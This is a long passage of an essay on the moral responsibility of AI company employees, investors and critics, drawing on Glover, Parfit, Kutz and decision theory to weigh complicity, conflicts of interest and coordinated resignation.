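A binding pledge to charity removes less of the conflict of interest than it seems to. Employees who have pledged their shares still want the share price to rise, because their favourite causes will get more. Anthropic's matching scheme strengthens this motive, since with the match a 10% fall in the price can cost charities $400,000 for every $1 million of shares an employee has pledged. Someone who cares more about charity than about their own wealth may mind that loss more than a personal one. The pledge reduces the conflict much more if the charity soon sells the shares and invests in something unrelated to AI, but many employees can't transfer their shares yet.

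Blind trusts have a similar weakness. The owner hands assets to a trustee, who trades them without telling the owner. But an employee who puts Anthropic shares into a trust knows the trust holds them until the trustee sells them. It might be better to instruct an outside manager to sell a fixed number of shares every month. The employee then wouldn't have to decide when to sell, and the conflict of interest would shrink steadily.

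Written exit conditions can guard against distortion by beliefs as well as by money, provided they name events that other people could recognise. An employee who writes "I will leave if the company releases a model that has failed the company's own test for deception" relies less on the judgement that may be going wrong than one who writes "I will leave if I come to think the company is reckless". The employee may still find a reason why a particular case doesn't count, but a friend with a copy of the conditions could object.

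Listing the weaknesses in one's own case has the best experimental support of the remedies discussed here. It nearly eliminated the bias in an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, although a half-hour negotiation can't show whether the benefit would last through years at a company. Twice a year, an employee could write down the strongest evidence that their work is making extinction more likely and discuss it with someone who would like them to quit.

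The remedies so far try to improve the judgement of people with a stake, but companies can also let somebody else judge. An outside evaluator such as METR owns no part of the company and doesn't need the model to succeed. But evaluators depend on the company for access, and some may hope to work there. They also can't stop a release unless a law or contract gives them that power. For a decision that could endanger everyone, it would be reasonable to require both an inside team without equity and an outside team that can publish its disagreement.

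### The biases of people who stay out

Abstaining can distort judgement too. Someone who has turned down a fortune has a strong motive to believe that the company is dangerous, because otherwise they gave the money up for nothing. Wei Dai refused to invest partly because he feared bias. He avoided the financial kind, but someone who refuses publicly may find it hard to admit later that the company did well.

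Critics can also have institutions to support. Bengio urges researchers to leave the AI companies, and he runs a nonprofit that wants to hire such researchers. Charities that warn about extinction would raise less money if the danger receded. These interests are usually smaller than an employee's shares in a frontier AI company, but as the law students showed, people can become biased without any money involved.

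But some outsiders have reason not to criticize AI companies. Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the biggest donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. A researcher who depends on their grants might hesitate to criticize the company even without owning shares in it.

People on either side can check their judgement for bias by changing one detail of the case. An Anthropic employee who admires the company's six-week training delay could ask what they would have thought if OpenAI had announced it. A critic who dismisses the delay as a publicity stunt could ask whether they would have condemned Anthropic for not delaying.

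## Whether taking part is wrong even if it changes nothing

Suppose a capabilities engineer has allowed for every bias and is right that, if they refuse a job, an equally good engineer will take it, do the same work and bring dangerous AI just as close. Taking the job then adds nothing to extinction risk, and refusing it would cost the engineer a lot of money.

This defence would excuse too much. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper that later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who thinks his country shouldn't develop chemical weapons but works on them because someone else would take the job if he didn't. Glover points out that someone would also be willing to work as a hired killer, or as chief torturer for the South African police. If the defence excuses the scientist, it seems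 to excuse the killer and the torturer too.

As a consequentialist, Glover accepts that if an act really changes nothing, its consequences can't make it wrong. But he thinks people often say their acts change nothing when those acts do make a difference.

### Many small harms

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, describes collective harm cases as those where things get worse if enough people act in a certain way, although no single act makes a difference. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any villager.

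Glover concludes that each bandit has still done a lunch's worth of harm. Under his principle of divisibility, someone who contributes a hundredth of a harm has done that much harm, even if nobody could detect it. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point in a 1984 chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse, so that together they cause agony. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that we shouldn't ignore such tiny effects on large numbers of people, but found his main arguments highly questionable.

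The principle is a reply to AI workers who say their own contribution is too small to matter. Nobody would notice if dangerous AI arrived two hours sooner, but if that raised the risk of extinction by two in a million, it would mean 16,000 expected deaths. A tiny risk of death is also easier to take seriously than a pain nobody can feel, because Parfit grants that an imperceptible harm may be no harm at all, whereas a tiny risk of death is still a risk. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk, a reactor with enough parts would soon melt down.

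The engineer with a perfect replacement has a better excuse than the bandits. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep 100 beans between them. If the engineer turns down the job, the replacement does the same work and the harm is the same, so dividing the harm among the participants doesn't explain why the engineer should refuse.

Parfit imagined two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man makes Parfit's death any more certain, but it would be absurd to say that neither does wrong. In 1984 Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On that view, two AI engineers who could each replace the other might both act wrongly. Philosophers have disagreed about what this commits him to. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Ben Eggleston thinks Parfit's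 view makes merely taking part morally important, which would conflict with other things Parfit says.

Parfit soon changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he argues that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. If neither gunman knew about the other, each attempted murder. If they agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to fire. If they made no agreement but each was certain the other would shoot, Parfit thinks whether they deserve blame depends on why they fired.

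On this later view, replaceable engineers are less blameworthy because they aren't trying to harm anyone. But they may still be to blame if accepting the job encourages others to do the same. Glover makes this point about the chemist. When a respected scientist takes the job, colleagues may think better of the work. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly change what his profession finds acceptable, which a rival who simply failed to get the job probably wouldn't do. The chemist could take the job and campaign against chemical weapons anyway, but most people would think him a hypocrite.

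If an engineer refuses to build AI, a replacement would do the same work, but the refusal could still influence other people. A famous person's refusal could matter more than their work, while a refusal by a junior engineer whom few people know might hardly matter at all. Glover admits that these side effects won't always be enough to defeat the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway.

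### A small chance of a large effect

Consequentialists have another reply for people who are only fairly sure that their acts change nothing. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens a farm raises, but one in every 25 triggers an order for a whole crate. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold should expect a purchase to add

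$$\frac{1}{25} \times 25 = 1 \text{ chicken}$$

That is the same number as if the butcher had replaced each chicken as he sold it. More generally, if $n$ people's acts do harm $B$ and bring benefits $g$, each act has an expected value of

$$\frac{g - B}{n}$$

If the harm outweighs the benefits, each person should refrain from taking part, even though most would have made no difference. Economists use similar reasoning when they estimate that an extra job-seeker adds a fraction of a job.

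The philosopher Mark Budolfson thinks this calculation often gives the wrong chance. His paper *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) uses the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. Richard has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would add one shirt on average only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the larger print run. But a customer who knows Richard's sales figures can be almost certain that this month's sales won't come near 18,000, so the expected effect of a purchase is close to zero.

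Budolfson argues that real supply chains have plenty of similar slack. Supermarkets throw away some meat, and ranchers base their herd sizes mostly on land, feed and money, not on tiny changes in the price of beef. The size of the slack matters less than how reliable it is. The philosopher Julia Nefsky raises the same doubt about tiny chances, according to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020).

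AI companies have slack too. Suppose a company can't start training its next model until new chips arrive in June, but the data will be ready by April. An extra data engineer who saves a day of work probably won't make the model arrive any sooner. If the chips are ready before the data, though, that engineer could bring the project forward by a day. The average effect of an extra engineer would be misleading in either situation, so it makes sense to use it only if the engineer can't tell which situation they're in.

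*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) gives a good reply to Budolfson, which is that slack wide enough to absorb one person's choice will often absorb a whole campaign's. A thousand extra customers wouldn't make Richard print more shirts either, so there is no conflict between what one customer should do and what a thousand should do. AI workers can't easily use slack as an excuse if they also believe that a thousand resignations would slow their company down. If the thousand resigned one after another, the separate effects would have to add up to the total, so some of the resignations must matter, though the first few might change nothing.

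Budolfson also describes how factory farmers could deliberately raise and waste so many extra animals that no customer's choice would affect production. On a strictly consequentialist view, buying the meat would then be fine, even though the farmers would be causing more suffering. An AI company could do something similar by keeping a list of qualified applicants long enough to replace anyone within a day. It is hard to believe that lengthening this list would make the jobs morally acceptable.

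### Responsibility for what others do

People who refuse such jobs often say that the work may go ahead, but not through them. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark in his Nobel lecture that a brave person takes no part in a lie, even if the lie comes to rule the world. One worry about the principle, as with the case of George the chemist, is that people who follow it are protecting their own virtue at other people's expense.

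Glover illustrates the worry with a story from Dostoevsky. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and an angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover thinks we can admire people who keep their hands clean and still believe they sometimes make the wrong choice.

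The philosopher Christopher Kutz gives a reason for refusing that depends less on personal purity. In his book *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people who intentionally take part in a harmful shared project are accountable for what they do together, even if their own part made no difference. His main example is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the destruction would have been almost the same without any one bomber, let alone any one crew member. But the airmen intended to help destroy the city, and Kutz thinks each of them is answerable to the survivors for that.

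A capabilities engineer likewise joins a frontier AI company to help build more powerful models. If building them wrongs the people it endangers, then on Kutz's account the engineer shares responsibility for that wrong by willingly helping, even if the company could easily have hired someone else.

Complicity can explain how responsibility for a wrong spreads to employees and investors, but critics first have to show that the company is doing wrong. If Amodei is right that having a careful company in the lead makes everyone safer, a consequentialist will see little wrong in Anthropic's work, though anyone who believes that nobody may risk eight billion people's lives without their consent will still strongly object to it.

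### Comparing four people's complicity

Kutz's account tells us less about how to compare a star researcher with a pension saver. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They require a causal contribution, but it doesn't have to be decisive. It is enough that the wrong could have depended on it, as it would have if the replacement had fallen ill. Roughly, they calculate blame as

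$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S)$$

Here $R$ is the person's responsibility for their own act, which depends on how freely they chose it and what they knew. $B$ is how bad the main wrong is, $C$ is how much the person contributed, and $S$ is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. $C$ depends partly on how central the contribution was and how easily it could be reversed.

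Nobody can put real numbers into this formula, but it helps distinguish four people who might profit from the same AI company. The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that the company is doing wrong.

| Factor | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher | Early investor | Index-fund holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse | High, with other good jobs available | High | High | Lower if an employer chooses the fund |
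| Knowledge of the danger | High | High | High for someone like Tallinn | Varies, but high for a believer who knows what the fund holds |
| Contribution | Large for a star, small for most juniors | Small, unless the company needs the work to release its models | Possibly large, if it helped the company get started | Almost none |
| Ease of reversing it | Can resign, but the company keeps the methods | Can resign, but the company keeps the methods | Can sell, but can't undo the company's start | Can sell, with almost nothing to undo |
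| Shared purpose | Usually wants more powerful models | Wants safer models, and may want the company to slow down | May want a safer company, but also a valuable one | Wants an ordinary return |

The capabilities researcher does badly on nearly every row. Being easy to replace makes their contribution less central, but it doesn't remove the shared purpose. An early investor could be as complicit as a star researcher, depending on how much the company needed the investor's money or reputation.

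The safety researcher is a harder case. Lepora and Goodin discuss the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees in Zaire after the 1994 genocide. The killers controlled many of the camps and took some of the aid to rebuild their forces. Some agencies withdrew because they refused to support murderers, while others stayed because the refugees would otherwise have gone hungry. Lepora and Goodin think an agency can be complicit and still be right to stay. Similarly, a safety researcher who helps a reckless company release its models can still be justified if the work protects enough people.

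The index-fund holder is almost blameless. Budolfson argues that a purchase doesn't support a bad company if it has no effect on the company's revenue, contrary to the common view that buyers support a company by giving it their money. This argument is even stronger for listed shares, because the buyer's money normally goes to another investor rather than to the company. The holder might still not want to be an owner, but that is closer to not wanting to wear a stolen coat than to not wanting to help the thief.

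What people knew or should have known is especially hard to judge. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote in an online discussion that the work probably reduces the risk of catastrophe, but has about a 25% chance of being a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. The employee objected to calling AI workers evil, because most of them don't believe they are doing harm. Another reader replied that people who work hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud still bear some responsibility, even if they didn't know.

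The employee conceded that negligence could be a fair charge against many AI workers. It fits someone who has heard the warnings and avoided thinking about them. Critics of someone who has carefully estimated the danger and gone ahead would instead have to accuse that person of taking too large a risk. The employee's belief that the work helps is a real defence, but it is only as strong as the reasons behind it.

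### Whether the profit is a separate wrong

Profiting from something terrible isn't always wrong. An undertaker can charge for a murder victim's funeral, and a surgeon can earn a good living from treating gunshot wounds. Neither helped cause the harm or took anything that belonged to the victim.

Philosophers have debated what people owe when they benefit from a wrong they didn't commit. In 1975 Robert Fullinwider imagined a neighbour who pays a firm to surface his driveway. A prankster changes the instructions, and the workers surface yours while you are out. Fullinwider thought you owed the neighbour nothing, because you never sought the benefit. Daniel Butt has since argued that even innocent beneficiaries can owe the victims something, because someone who sincerely thinks a wrong should never have happened should be willing to help undo its effects and not simply keep the gains.

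Avia Pasternak also distinguishes people who have a benefit forced on them from people who welcome it. A saver whose employer invests part of their pension in Alphabet is more like the owner of the driveway. An investor who buys Anthropic shares because they expect the race to pay well has welcomed the benefit, even if the purchase doesn't speed up the race.

On these views, a person may owe something quite different from a moral offset, which depends on how much harm they do. Suppose an investor makes $20,000 from listed AI shares. By the rough estimates for a holding of $125,000, donating about $1 to AI safety would offset the harm. But if the $20,000 came from wrongdoing, the investor may owe much of it to the people the company endangers, however little harm the shares did.

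Such a debt would be hard to pay. A thief's heir can return a stolen painting, but nobody would be left to compensate after extinction. The money could help only if it were paid beforehand, to make everyone safer. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit is close to what Butt's view would require, but the view would require it only if the company is wronging people. If frontier AI turns out well and its makers took reasonable care, there may be no wrongful gains to give up.

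An engineer's salary also raises a question of fairness. If other worried people refuse these jobs, AI companies have to pay slightly more to fill them, so the engineer profits from their restraint while enjoying whatever safety it brings. Glover doubts that fairness matters when one person's opting out makes nobody else's task harder, as when someone doesn't bother to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on his paper, replies that people who care about fairness think it matters even when nobody bears an extra burden. That reply is plausible here, but it may show only that the engineer owes something to those who refused, not that the engineer must refuse too.

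### Choosing for everyone like you

Many people answer the no-difference defence by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Glover reports an objection from the philosopher David Lyons that the answer depends on what "that" means. If every chemist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But the scientist proposes only that chemists take such jobs when an equally qualified person otherwise would. Lyons argues that if everyone followed that rule, the result would be no worse than if the scientist followed it alone.

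Glover thinks that leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can lead to disaster. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country followed.

People who use policy-level reasoning ask a more careful version of the same question. They choose as if for everyone whose decision resembles their own, not for everyone in the world. For example, you might play a game against an exact copy of yourself in another room, where each of you can cooperate or betray the other and you can't communicate. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what your choice causes, you should betray your copy if that gets you a better result whatever the copy does. Under functional decision theory, you should treat your choice as the result of a way of thinking that you and your copy share. If you cooperate,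 so will your copy, and you will both do better than if you both betrayed each other.

The difference could matter a lot for AI workers. Take the capabilities researcher whose work adds 2 in a million to extinction risk, and whose safety efforts and donations remove 0.3 in a million. If the industry would have done 90% of the work anyway, the job lowers the risk by 0.1 in a million. Now suppose 1,000 researchers like this face the same choice, and the industry could replace only 30% of their work if they all refused. Counted as a group, each of them changes the risk by

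$$(1 - 0.3) \times 2 - 0.3 = +1.1$$

in a million. Together they add 1,100 in a million, which means 8.8 million expected deaths, although each could correctly say that their own job made the world slightly safer.

Safety researchers may reach the opposite conclusion. Although one of them might be easy to replace, a thousand wouldn't be. If their work reduces the risk from AI more than it adds to it by speeding AI up, they have a stronger reason to stay when they choose as a group than when each chooses alone.

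Tallinn accepts that the criticism of his investments is fair from this point of view. He thinks he and Wei Dai plausibly belong to the same group of decision-makers, so he can't dismiss the question of what would have happened if everyone like them had refused.

Dai refused to invest, but he doesn't endorse this argument for refusing. He says decision theory is in such a poor state that he doesn't know how to apply these ideas to people. His best guess is that people's decisions have very little of the connection to one another that the argument requires. People differ in their tolerance for risk, moral views, readiness to give money away and trust in others, so the group whose choices are linked to yours may be tiny, perhaps just copies of you in other possible universes. Dai relies on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics instead.

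In the example of the 1,000 researchers, whether the job looks harmful depends on how many people one person's choice stands for. If the replaceable share of their work falls steadily from 90% to 30% as more of them refuse, the job starts to look harmful once that number reaches about 85. Dai guesses that it is little more than one. A reader suggested that people's decisions could be connected to different degrees, so one choice might count partly for many others. That is possible, but nobody knows how to measure how strong those connections are.

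Another reader raised a problem with persuading people this way. Suppose an engineer refuses a job only because of functional decision theory. Most other engineers have never heard of it, so they aren't following the same reasoning and will choose as they would have anyway. The engineer's refusal would be connected only with the refusals of the few others who use the theory.

Carlsmith considers the argument applied to whole companies. If the AI race is a dilemma that all the companies should escape together, perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, and stop. He answers that some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does. Their decisions aren't correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic would be mistaken to choose as if they were.

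This is a good reason for one company not to stop alone in the hope that its rivals are thinking the same way. It is a weaker defence of an individual worker, whose decision may resemble those of other worried workers even if it is nothing like a reckless chief executive's. Some competitors may also be more willing to stop together than Carlsmith could assume, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the staff letter on pacing AI in July 2026, eight months after he made this argument.

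Even if this decision theory is doubtful, one person's choice can still influence what others do. Glover describes spirals, in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to follow. For example, a small party that wins a few more votes looks less hopeless at the next election. Resignations could work similarly if each one made it easier for worried colleagues to leave.

Workers could also openly coordinate their choices. A capabilities engineer who thinks that resigning alone would be pointless could promise to resign if 500 colleagues made the same promise. Nobody would then have to give up a salary by resigning alone. OpenAI's staff showed that this kind of coordination is possible in 2023, when they jointly threatened to resign to bring Altman back, although persuading as many people to risk their shares for safety would be much harder. But an engineer who says "it makes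 no difference if I leave" would need a different reason for refusing to make this promise.
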